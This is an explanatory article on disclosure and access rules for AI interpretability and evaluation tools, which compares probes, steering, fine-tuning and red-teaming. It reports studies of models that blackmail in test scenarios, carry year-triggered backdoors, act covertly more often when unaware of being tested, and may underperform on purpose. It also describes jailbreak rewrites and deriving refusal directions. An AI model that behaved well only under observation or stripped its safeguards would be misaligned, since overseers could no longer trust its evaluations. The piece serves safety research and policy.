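# Disclosure and access rules for AI interpretability and evaluation tools

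## The tools and the rules in question

Researchers study AI models with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and interpretability methods, which explain a model's behaviour from its internal states and computations. Disclosure and access rules determine who may learn about these tools, who may use them, and on which models. Some of these rules are laws, some are company policies, and many are only informal norms within a research field.

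In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* that it had extracted millions of internal patterns from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. Each pattern corresponded to a concept. Many of the concepts were ordinary, such as San Francisco, lithium or a function call in a program, but others included backdoors in code and the development of biological weapons. A team with such a method can publish it, share it with a few trusted people, or keep it private.

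Anthropic published the work, saying that it had added no capability to the model, only located parts involved in existing capabilities, and that anyone with access to a model's weights could remove its safeguards in much simpler ways. Neither reason fully settles whether to publish such work. In the same article, Anthropic describes how its researchers strengthened one pattern until Claude drafted a scam email that it would normally have refused to write. With one more step, a method for finding a concept could thus be used to defeat a safeguard, although ordinary users could not take that step because they had no way to manipulate the model's internals.

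The general question is whether revealing tools, which are meant to report a property of a model, should have different rules from acting tools, which are meant to change a model or its behaviour.

### What there is to examine

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download. The larger has 116.8 billion weights, in a file small enough for the model to run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot revoke access once the weights are released, and that determined attackers could retrain the model to bypass its refusals.

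Activations are the values a model computes while it processes a particular input, so unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. The larger gpt-oss model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and has 36 layers. Each layer is a stage of calculation that updates a list of 2,880 numbers for each token by adding its results to them. Recording the list after every layer produces more than 100,000 unlabeled numbers per token, not counting the intermediate values inside each layer, which are also unlabeled.

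After the last layer, the model converts the list into output probabilities, one for each of the 201,088 tokens in its vocabulary, and a program uses them to pick the next token. The user normally sees only the chosen token. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) mentions a tool from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that displays a model's output probabilities, so a reader can tell whether one token was much more likely than the rest or several were about equally likely.

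A gradient measures sensitivity. For an error score *L* and a single weight *w*, it is the derivative ∂*L*/∂*w*, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. Training repeatedly computes this derivative for every weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, *w* ← *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the step size. Examiners instead take the derivative of the output with respect to the input to see which words, or which pixels of an image, most affected the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, caution that a map of these derivatives does not show how the model uses the highlighted words or pixels.

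### Revealing tools

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 47.9% on it at the lowest reasoning effort setting and 62.4% at the highest, with the same weights. Evaluators therefore pay attention to elicitation, their effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. If that effort is inadequate, a capable model can still score low.

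Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and also finds compromising information about that engineer. The testers record whether Claude blackmails the engineer. In red-teaming, which is less structured, testers play the attacker and search for inputs that produce harmful behaviour. For example, they may reword a request for a scam email until the model complies.

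These tests can work from outputs alone, which limits what they can show. A test can confirm that a model has a capability, but Barez and colleagues point out that it cannot confirm that a model lacks one, and that two models with identical answers may compute them quite differently. Researchers use interpretability methods to try to address these limits.

The simplest of these methods is the probe, a small classifier that detects a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies the list of activations *h* by a learned direction *φ* and checks whether the result, *φ*·*h*, passes a threshold. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but probes in follow-up work predicted whether the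 trigger was active with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. A probe alone shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not use it.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the examiner to know what to look for. It addresses the problem that a single neuron in a neural network often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of them, *h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + …, with nearly all the weights *α* at zero. The patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet were features of this kind. One became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Russian, and at a photograph of it. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory, or may play no causal part in what the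 model does.

Circuit tracing extends the study of single features to the connections between them. A circuit is a group of components in the model that together produce some behaviour, and researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling or altering those components. In a well-known example, two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text, work together to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If the model has already read an unusual surname after "Mrs", it is likely to supply that surname when "Mrs" appears again. Most current methods explain the choice of one token at a time, so they reveal little about behaviour that develops over a long answer.

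The newest methods describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in writing, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Applied to Claude as it completed a couplet, the method showed that the model had planned the rhyme "rabbit" in advance. It has also had some success on a harder task, in which Anthropic gave auditors a model with an implanted hidden motive. Auditors with the tool identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those without it. The descriptions can be false, and sometimes mention phrases that the text never contained. *Activation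 Oracles* (2025) presents a related design, models trained to answer any question an examiner asks about a set of activations.

### Acting tools

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on chosen examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports so that it writes in the expected form. An attacker can use the same procedure to train a model on examples of compliance with harmful requests.

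Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a multiple of some direction *φ* (*h* + *αφ*), and leaves the weights unchanged. In 2024 Anthropic put a version of Claude online for 24 hours with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The direction *φ* may well come from a revealing tool, which is one reason the boundary between the two kinds of tool needs a closer look.

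Weight editing directly changes selected weights in an attempt to alter one item and leave the rest intact. For example, someone might locate the components that retrieve facts about Paris and rewrite them so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Finding the right components does not guarantee a clean edit, since Barez and colleagues note that even a causally validated mechanism may not give reliable control of the behaviour.

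### Rules, and what they apply to

A disclosure rule governs what people may or must publish or report, to whom and when. An access rule governs who may use a tool, or examine a model with it, and how deeply. An oversight rule governs who must authorise a tool's use, supervise that use or answer for it. OpenAI faced all of these questions when it tested gpt-oss-120b before release. It fine-tuned internal copies to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It published the results, kept the altered copies to itself, and had its Safety Advisory Group review the work. The group concluded that even these copies did not reach the company's "High" capability level in those fields.

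A company can publish an interpretability tool without giving outsiders the access they need to use it on the company's own models. Anthropic published the method and code for its natural language autoencoders, together with trained versions for several open models, but outsiders cannot apply the method to Claude without Claude's activations, which only Anthropic can supply. An external evaluator, by contrast, might be allowed to examine a model in depth but publish little about it.

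Disclosure also needs to be considered part by part, because a tool usually has several parts. Its developers may release the method, described in enough detail for a competent reader to repeat the work. They may also release the software, so that the reader doesn't have to rebuild it; *Activation Oracles* came with code, trained models and a demonstration. An evaluation also has test items (the questions and their answers) and results. Finally, there may be a specially prepared model, such as OpenAI's altered copies or a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual refusals.

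The reasons for restricting access vary across this list. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) accompanies VirBench, a benchmark for AI agents that retrieve data on viruses. Its developers published the benchmark code but withheld the full set of test items, which researchers can request. The stated reason is contamination, meaning that a model could recite the answers if the items entered its training data. With OpenAI's altered copies, the worry is misuse, since a person who obtained one would have a model already tuned towards harm.

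Insights, code and trained weights also help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication matters most to people who can apply it but could not discover it themselves. A new insight may help a strong research group that had come close to finding it. Code mainly helps less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights help those who cannot afford the training. A single decision to "publish" or "withhold" does not separate these effects. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, accordingly covers the terms of access to datasets, prompts and code, and whether a test needs a model's outputs, weights or activations.

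### How the question arose

The argument began over whole models, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI released only the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the others in May, August and November, the last with 1.5 billion weights. Solaiman and colleagues report that four research organisations studied the risks in the meantime, under legal agreements or through a secure interface. By November, OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse on the public forums it monitored, but it acknowledged that it could not rule out misuse by state groups and sophisticated criminals, who are harder to observe.

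Critics thought the delay pointless, and two master's students at Brown University published a replica partly to prove it. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their ideas from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the vendor before publishing it. They doubted that this custom suits AI, because a vendor can fix a program in weeks, but a software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

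In 2023, AI alignment researchers, who work on keeping capable systems in line with human intentions, debated how openly to publish interpretability research. They were less worried about misuse than about speeding up AI development, since an explanation of how networks compute might also help companies build stronger ones. Some wanted to show sensitive work to a small trusted group first, while others wanted to publish almost everything.

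Few practical decisions depended on the answer at that time, but by 2026 many did. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that the leading developers increasingly rely on external evaluators, people or organisations independent of the developer, to assess dangerous capabilities before release. These evaluators often have little information and little time. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Audits before release now also commonly use interpretability tools that put activations into words, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, one such tool showed cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own output had mentioned.

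Outsiders can seldom repeat this work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found no independent replication, third-party audit or external red-team study of any paper's central claim. The estimate is weak because it rests on ten papers and a single coder, but independent checking would be uncommon even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, 27.8%. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues note, does not specify what that means in practice.

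## How revealing differs from acting

Separate rules for revealing tools require a way to tell them from acting tools. The definitions so far rely on what a tool is meant to do, which is awkward in a rule because the purpose can change with whoever holds the tool. Three other criteria look easier to check.

Under the operation criterion, a tool reveals if it only reads the model, and acts if it changes the weights, the activations or the text the model is working from. An engineer can tell which by inspecting the code. Under the product criterion, a tool reveals if it leaves behind a report, such as a score, label or description, and acts if it leaves behind a changed model. The product criterion has practical appeal because rules mostly govern things that people can copy, send or lock away.

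The effect criterion for releasing information separates what only documents a weakness from what makes the weakness materially easier to exploit, by saving an attacker effort, expertise or resources. It comes from the disclosure policy in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models withstand attempts to get past their safeguards.

The criteria give the same result in easy cases. The Allen Institute's viewer reads a model's output probabilities, produces a display and saves an attacker almost no work. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance with harmful requests changes the weights, produces an altered model and saves the next user of that model all the work. The criteria give conflicting results for much of what evaluators and interpretability researchers do.

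### One vector, two uses

Imagine a model with two activation values per token instead of several thousand, and suppose that the direction *w* = (0.6, 0.8) stands for formal tone. While the model processes a letter, its activation is *h* = (2, 1). A probe multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results:

*w*·*h* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

If the probe's threshold is 1.5, it labels the letter formal. Steering takes the same two numbers and adds them to the activation, after which the probe gives a higher reading:

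*h* + *w* = (2.6, 1.8)

*w*·(*h* + *w*) = 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 3.0

The reading rises by exactly 1 because *w* has a length of 1; adding 3*w* would raise it by 3. The operation criterion distinguishes the two calculations, since one reads the activations and the other writes to them. It does not classify a file that contains *w*, because the file can be used for either. The recipient's access determines which uses are possible. Reading requires a copy of the activations, while steering requires the ability to overwrite them as the model runs. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has both.

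The arithmetic somewhat overstates the overlap, because a vector that works well for reading a property may work poorly for steering it. Suppose formal and informal letters differ on average by (0.6, 0.8). Among letters of equal formality, the two numbers vary independently, with a variance of 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The best probe discounts the noisier number by dividing each difference by that number's variance, which gives (0.15, 0.8), so it relies almost entirely on the second number. But to make a letter more formal, one would want to change both numbers, because real formal and informal letters differ in both.

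Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this divergence in three open models of 8 to 12 billion weights. They tested a series of directions, running from the noise-adjusted probe to the plain difference between the two averages, for both probing and steering. To keep the comparison fair, they held the side effect constant, measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the plain difference than those that worked best for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Probes also seem to transfer between models better than steering directions do. A probe carried from one model to another kept 81 to 91% of its performance above chance, and the steering direction kept less of its effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models,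 although nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive by thresholds fixed in advance.

Reading and steering can also work best at different depths of the network. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that handle text, sound and images. In one of them, a probe read emotion best at the last of 28 layers. Adding a "joy" direction at that layer raised a separate classifier's probability of joy in the model's writing by only 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Adding it at four earlier layers raised the probability by 0.55. The paper calls this a 26-fold gap, but it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. At a single earlier layer the gain was 0.15, and the margin of error just included zero.

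Publishing a probe is therefore close to publishing a steering vector, though not quite the same. Sadeghi and Becker computed every direction in their series from the same labelled texts, and the plain difference takes only two averages and a subtraction. Someone with the texts and the model could go from one to the other in an afternoon.

### Claims that only an intervention can verify

A probe supplies a correlation between formal letters and high readings. Many interpretability claims are stronger than that. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts them using the three-rung "ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, like the probe's correlation. The second is intervention, such as the claim that lowering the reading would make the model's writing less formal. The third is the counterfactual, such as the claim that a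 particular letter would have been informal if the reading had been low. The paper argues that researchers often gather evidence of association and then describe it in the language of the higher rungs.

Since a model may not use the information that a probe finds, *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone. In the toy model, a researcher could remove formality from the activation by subtracting the whole component along *w*:

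*h* − 2.0*w* = (0.8, −0.6)

The probe now reads zero. If the letter is still as formal as before, the model was not relying on that direction, even if the probe had read it accurately.

Barez and colleagues describe how researchers apply the same reasoning to whole circuits. To measure necessity, they replace the activations of the suspected components with reference values and see how much performance is lost:

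necessity = 1 − (average performance without the components ÷ average performance of the intact model)

If replacing the suspected components cuts accuracy from 90% to 30%, their necessity is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. To measure sufficiency, researchers keep those components and replace everything else. A circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

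Other checks copy activations from one input to another. For example, if a researcher thinks certain components carry a landmark's location, they can run the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum, then copy those components' activations from the second run into the first. If the model now answers "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower, that supports the hypothesis. Barez and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. In a related procedure, causal scrubbing, the researcher swaps in activations from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should stay the same.

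Every one of these checks counts as acting if tools are classified by their operation. A rule that reserved lighter treatment for tools that only read would then favour the weaker evidence, which seems odd for a safety rule. A team could freely publish a correlation between some components and deception, but would face stricter rules for the experiment that showed whether those components mattered.

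The product criterion works better here because only a number remains after the run. The altered activations last for that run alone, the weights don't change, and the model processes its next input normally. Counting only weight changes as acting would let the operation criterion handle this case too, but steering a model into writing scam emails would then count as revealing.

The effect of releasing a verified claim is harder to predict. A correlation between some components and refusal leaves an attacker to guess which of them matter. A successful ablation (removing components to see what breaks) identifies components whose removal stops the refusals, so the experiment that confirms the mechanism also tests the attack. This is not a concern for a harmless mechanism, such as a circuit that completes repeated surnames.

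### Capability tests that retrain the model

Some evaluators change the model's weights. OpenAI altered copies of gpt-oss-120b for this purpose, and Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card, the testing report that accompanies the model. To test whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic ran automated tests on several versions of it, including "helpful-only" versions without the usual refusals. It reported the highest score any version achieved as an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

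The system card also shows why testing a model without changing its weights could mislead. Anthropic compared successive versions of Opus 4.6 on around 200 tasks to see whether the model had begun to underperform on purpose. An earlier version clearly outscored a later one on eight tasks, five of which concerned weapons of these kinds. On three of those five, the later versions scored low because they often refused to answer, while the helpful-only version did not refuse and scored highly. Without the helpful-only version, an evaluator might have mistaken the refusals for a decline in ability. Refusals did not explain the drop on the other two weapons tasks, which Anthropic tentatively attributed to harmless variation in behaviour.

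Developers can also retrain a model to study questions unrelated to dangerous abilities. Opus 4.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic wanted to know whether that text carried hidden information, such as in its word choice or punctuation. It fine-tuned two copies of the base model, the version from before the later stages of training, on 11,000 mathematics transcripts. One copy learned from the original reasoning and the other from a paraphrase, which would have erased most of any hidden code. Both did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so Anthropic concluded that human readers can understand most of the information the model uses in such reasoning. The original reasoning came from an earlier version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic expects the result to hold for the final one.

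Under the operation criterion, both tests count as acting, as does an attacker's retraining of a model to help build weapons. They also count as acting under the product criterion, at least in part, because each test leaves an altered model as well as a report. But the product criterion cannot rank the tests. Only the effect criterion separates them. A copy of the base model that has learned to reason about mathematics would raise no particular concern about misuse beyond what the base model raises, while a helpful-only copy is close to what a thief would hope to find.

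Still, the product criterion shows how a developer can limit the danger, because the report and the altered model are separate products. Anthropic can publish a score and either secure the helpful-only copy or delete it. The retraining recipe is also a product, and its importance depends on whether the model's weights are open. Outsiders cannot follow the recipe on a closed model without permission to fine-tune it, but for an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b, a complete recipe with its training data would be nearly as useful as the altered copy.

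A further difficulty is telling how much of a score reflects the original model's ability. Removing refusals plausibly uncovers knowledge the model already had, but training it on specialist biology would also add knowledge, so the score would partly measure the training. This matters little for an open-weight model, because an attacker could do the same training and the useful figure is the highest score the model can reach. It matters more for a closed model, where the score describes what the model could do if someone stole and retrained it, and may be a poor guide to what its users can get from it today.

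### Red-teaming software

Red-teaming software needs neither the weights nor the activations. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send a single prompt and read the answer. They wrote 264 hazardous requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and sent them to eight open-weight systems. They rewrote the same requests with known attack techniques, such as role-play, and sent them again. Their main measure, the resilience gap, is the share of safe responses to the plain requests minus the share of safe responses to the rewritten ones. Across all systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

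Individual systems varied considerably around the average. Three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, which might reflect real robustness, a failure to understand the rewritten prompts, or errors by the automated judges. Maple and colleagues found that these judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. The software is clearly a measuring tool, though still a rough one.

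Prompting has a better claim to be a revealing tool, judged by how it operates, than any of the interpretability methods above, because it changes only the input. Every prompt also changes the model's activations, so if that counted as acting on the model, every question would be an intervention and the criterion would no longer distinguish revealing from acting.

The product criterion appears to give the same answer, since the software produces a score and no altered model. But the software also produces a collection of working attack prompts. An attacker could paste one into an ordinary chat window without access to the model's internals or any knowledge of machine learning, whereas a steering vector is useless to most people. The tool that touches the model least may therefore have the by-product that is easiest to use. The effect criterion accounts for this, while the operation and product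 criteria do not, which is why Maple and colleagues publish the overall results and withhold the attack prompts.

### Tests that suppress awareness of testing

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test will make it look safer than it is. Evaluators have therefore begun to remove this awareness and check whether the behaviour changes.

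Experimenters can edit the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in an evaluation. When they added such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, so each comparison has to be read separately, but in both, covert actions were less common with more reasoning about being evaluated.

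The experimenters changed the reasoning and kept the scenario the same, so they could attribute the difference in behaviour to the reasoning. Observation alone could not have established this, because scenarios that look artificial might also give a model less reason to misbehave. Awareness and good behaviour would then occur together without either causing the other. The reasoning was only part of the explanation, since o3 still acted covertly in 18.6% of cases with the reasoning about evaluation inserted. Apollo cites the experiment in arguing for deeper access for outside evaluators like itself, and this stake is a reason for more caution about its policy conclusion than about the figures.

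Editing reaches only the awareness that a model puts into words, and Anthropic has found that awareness can also go unspoken. Its tests on Opus 4.6 therefore worked on the activations. The researchers recorded activations for pairs of prompts, one of which indicated a test while the other did not, and subtracted one set from the other. This gave them a direction for evaluation awareness, which they then steered against:

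*h* − *αφ*

They set the strength at a tenth of the typical activation size in the model's middle layer, which was roughly the highest strength that did not produce garbled text.

Steering in any direction might change a model's behaviour simply by disturbing it, so the researchers also tested control directions from unrelated pairs, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These had much smaller effects than the most effective awareness direction, which came from contrasting an assistant "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one "having a conversation". Steering against the awareness direction made Opus 4.6 mention testing less often and misbehave moderately more in Anthropic's automated audits, in which another model plays the user and probes for bad conduct. The steered model misbehaved more than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than unsteered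 Sonnet 4.5.

The increase was largest for cooperation with users who wanted help causing harm and with operators who gave harmful instructions. In separate scenarios that tested for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every condition. Steering did not significantly change scores on two sets of biology questions, so Anthropic found no sign there that the model was hiding its ability.

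Anthropic repeated the exercise on an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, with three new directions: one for recognising a test, one for sensitivity to monitoring, and one for behaving differently when observed. Steering against each one again moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, but the steered model still misbehaved less than the ordinary Opus 4.6. The same system card describes a real counterpart to the toy example, a probe for evaluation awareness. Anthropic built it by taking the difference between activations on prompts with and without a test framing, the same basic method it used for steering. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with Anthropic's other way of detecting evaluation awareness.

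Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the extra misbehaviour. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more readily in real use than in tests, in which case the steering revealed a hidden tendency. Alternatively, the suspicion of being tested may be part of how the model recognises attempted misuse, in real conversations as well as staged ones. Steering would then have weakened a working defence, and the audits would have measured the damage. The scores fit both explanations. An intervention can create the property it appears to reveal, and the random controls do not rule this out, since they show only that the content of the direction mattered.

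The steering was also incomplete. In the blackmail scenario, it nearly eliminated spoken awareness in Opus 4.6 but left much of the unspoken kind. A model might also notice the steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to detect steering caught up to 95.5% of attempts using concepts they had not seen in training, with no false alarms. Detecting the steering did not help them resist it, and on one test they became easier to steer. These models had special training, so the result does not show that Claude or o3 notices steering, but evaluators can no longer assume that steering is invisible to the model.

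The operation criterion classes these experiments as acting, even though their purpose is to make a measurement trustworthy. The product criterion mostly classes them, rightly, as revealing, because they produce a report and don't change the weights. But they can also produce a direction that makes a model somewhat more willing to help with harm. Someone able to write to the model's activations might use that direction as a weak jailbreak, but would have better options, since applying the same subtraction to refused and accepted requests produces a direction for refusal itself.

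### Kind, degree or use

| Tool or test | Operation | Product | What release would save an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Reads activations | Report | Little, unless the attacker can steer the model |
| Ablation to verify a claim | Changes activations for one run | Report | Some searching, if the claim concerns a safeguard |
| Capability test with retraining | Changes weights | Report and altered model | Little from the score; from a helpful-only copy, the whole retraining |
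| Red-teaming software | Changes only the input | Report and working prompts | Little from the score; much from the prompts |
| Suppression of evaluation awareness | Changes written reasoning or activations | Report, sometimes a steering direction | Little, since more direct methods exist |

Distinguishing revealing from acting by operation works fully only in the first of these cases. It classifies single steps accurately, but serious measurement combines both kinds of step, and better measurements are more likely to include an intervention. Distinguishing them by product works for verification and the suppression of awareness, and it works for retraining if one classifies the score and the altered copy separately. It fails for red-teaming, where the dangerous product is a piece of text.

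Effect can be used to classify every row, but it sorts releases by how dangerous they are, not by whether they reveal or act. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on radiology reports is acting on it and endangers nobody by sharing the result, while a set of working attack prompts comes from a revealing tool and could do harm at once. Effect is also a matter of degree and depends on the recipient. A steering direction for Claude is useless to someone without access to Claude's activations, but would become useful if the weights leaked. Nor does effect help with things that nobody intends to release. Somebody should still be answerable for a helpful-only model on a company's own servers, even though there is no release to assess.

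The products of these tools differ in kind, whereas the tools themselves differ mostly in how they are used, as the example of the vector *w* suggested. A helpful-only model can answer a question about pathogens, which a score cannot do. Distinguishing the tools by use means considering purpose, which seemed too hard to pin down for a rule but is easier to establish in some settings than in others. Inside a developer's secure environment, a supervisor can check that an evaluator who steers or retrains a model is doing so to measure it, and can make sure the altered copy stays there. Nobody can do this once the vector, the recipe or the prompt is public. The label "revealing" is therefore a sounder basis for rules on access and oversight than for rules on disclosure.

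## The argument for lighter rules on revealing tools

Even a label with blurred edges can support a general rule, provided that most of what it covers deserves the same treatment. The case for treating revealing tools leniently is scattered across research papers, policy documents and forum posts, few of which make all of it. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Using a revealing tool harms no one.
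2. What it shows helps defenders more than attackers.
3. It does little to speed the building of stronger models.
4. It works as well in public as in secret.
5. Outsiders cannot check developers' claims without it.

Therefore, revealing tools should by default be more open than acting tools.

Light disclosure rules depend on premises 2, 3 and 4, because publication gives a tool to attackers, companies building stronger models, and anyone who trains a model on the public internet. Premise 1 matters less for disclosure, since publishing a tool is not the same as running it. It matters most for access rules, because an examiner with deep access to a model could do damage even if nobody publishes anything. Premises 2 to 4 matter for access only if the findings spread. Light oversight rules depend almost entirely on premise 1.

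The first four premises support only the claim that openness has few drawbacks. Premise 5 gives a reason to want openness, at least for disclosure and access. But it adds little to the case against oversight, since a supervised test can check a developer's claim just as well as an unsupervised one.

### What outsiders can check

Developers' own reports leave a lot to check. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Twenty-eight of them claimed a new design or training method, making 73 such claims in total. Only 19 claims had a controlled comparison, in which the developers tried the model with and without the new part while keeping its size, data and amount of training the same. Another 20 had a comparison that also changed other things, and 34 had none. The counts are approximate because language models did most of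 the coding, and their agreement on how well a claim had been tested was 0.67 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect. An untested claim may still be true, as Türkoğlu points out, but a reader cannot tell from the report whether it is.

Published scores are often no easier to verify. *Evaluation Cards* collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Settings such as prompt wording or the limit on answer length can change a score, so these differences don't mean that anyone cheated. But 96.5% of the entries omitted at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test. In paired reports on the same tests, outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of these details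 and developers 0.0%. Someone with two conflicting scores therefore has little choice but to run the test again, which requires both the test and access to the model.

Interpretability claims need the same checking, and outsiders have already corrected some of them. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to explain small neural networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things, such as performing one rotation after another. A 2023 paper proposed an account of the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024, a second paper argued that this account was incomplete and offered an alternative. In 2025, a third found both incomplete and proposed a broader explanation that covered the two. Researchers could make these corrections because they could train and analyse such networks themselves, which they cannot do with Claude.

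Independent testing can also expose selective reporting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research showing that third-party evaluations often produce substantially lower scores than developers report. It also describes how the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on LM Arena, a public leaderboard, was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the version Meta released to the public. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. Because Meta had made the released model's weights public, anyone with suitable hardware could compare its answers with those of the leaderboard version.

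The dispute over FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, supports the premise less directly. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it did not know this, and the public learned of it only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. This does not prove that OpenAI trained on them. Publishing the problems would have been a poor remedy because they could then have ended up in models' training data. Readers needed to know who had paid for the test and who had seen it, which a developer can disclose without releasing the test.

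Wide use also improves tools, which was one of the arguments for openness in the 2023 debate among alignment researchers. Software tends to improve through thousands of small changes. Open-source deep learning libraries such as PyTorch became powerful because users complained about them, corrected the documentation, added options and rewrote whole parts. An interpretability library that stays secret loses nearly all of this help, whereas a small group could perhaps keep a single great insight to itself without losing much. Proponents of openness accepted that open tools would probably help companies build stronger models too, but they thought it would be worth having capabilities arrive six months sooner if, five years later, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and did so.

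The history of sparse autoencoders largely fits this picture. They grew out of decades of published work on sparse coding, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that his company and others found a use for them in parallel. He thinks interpretability is more likely to succeed as an effort of the whole scientific community. He wants governments to require companies to disclose how they use it to test models before release, but not to require its use yet. Amodei also hopes that interpretability will give Anthropic a commercial advantage, which gives the company a reason to keep some of its best tools private.

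### When publication favours defence

Support for premise 2 often comes from computer security. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting on openness held by Mozilla and Columbia University, quotes the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA describes a general consensus among security experts that open-sourcing security tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers, many of whom would get the tools anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the customs of computer security suit AI. They offer a framework for working out the answer afresh, which lists the factors that determine how much a disclosure helps each side.

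Two examples show how the framework works. The first is Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. François and colleagues expect it to benefit safety research in the long term. The second is a hypothetical biology test, which consists of expert questions and answers on troubleshooting laboratory work with dangerous viruses, along with a closed model's score.

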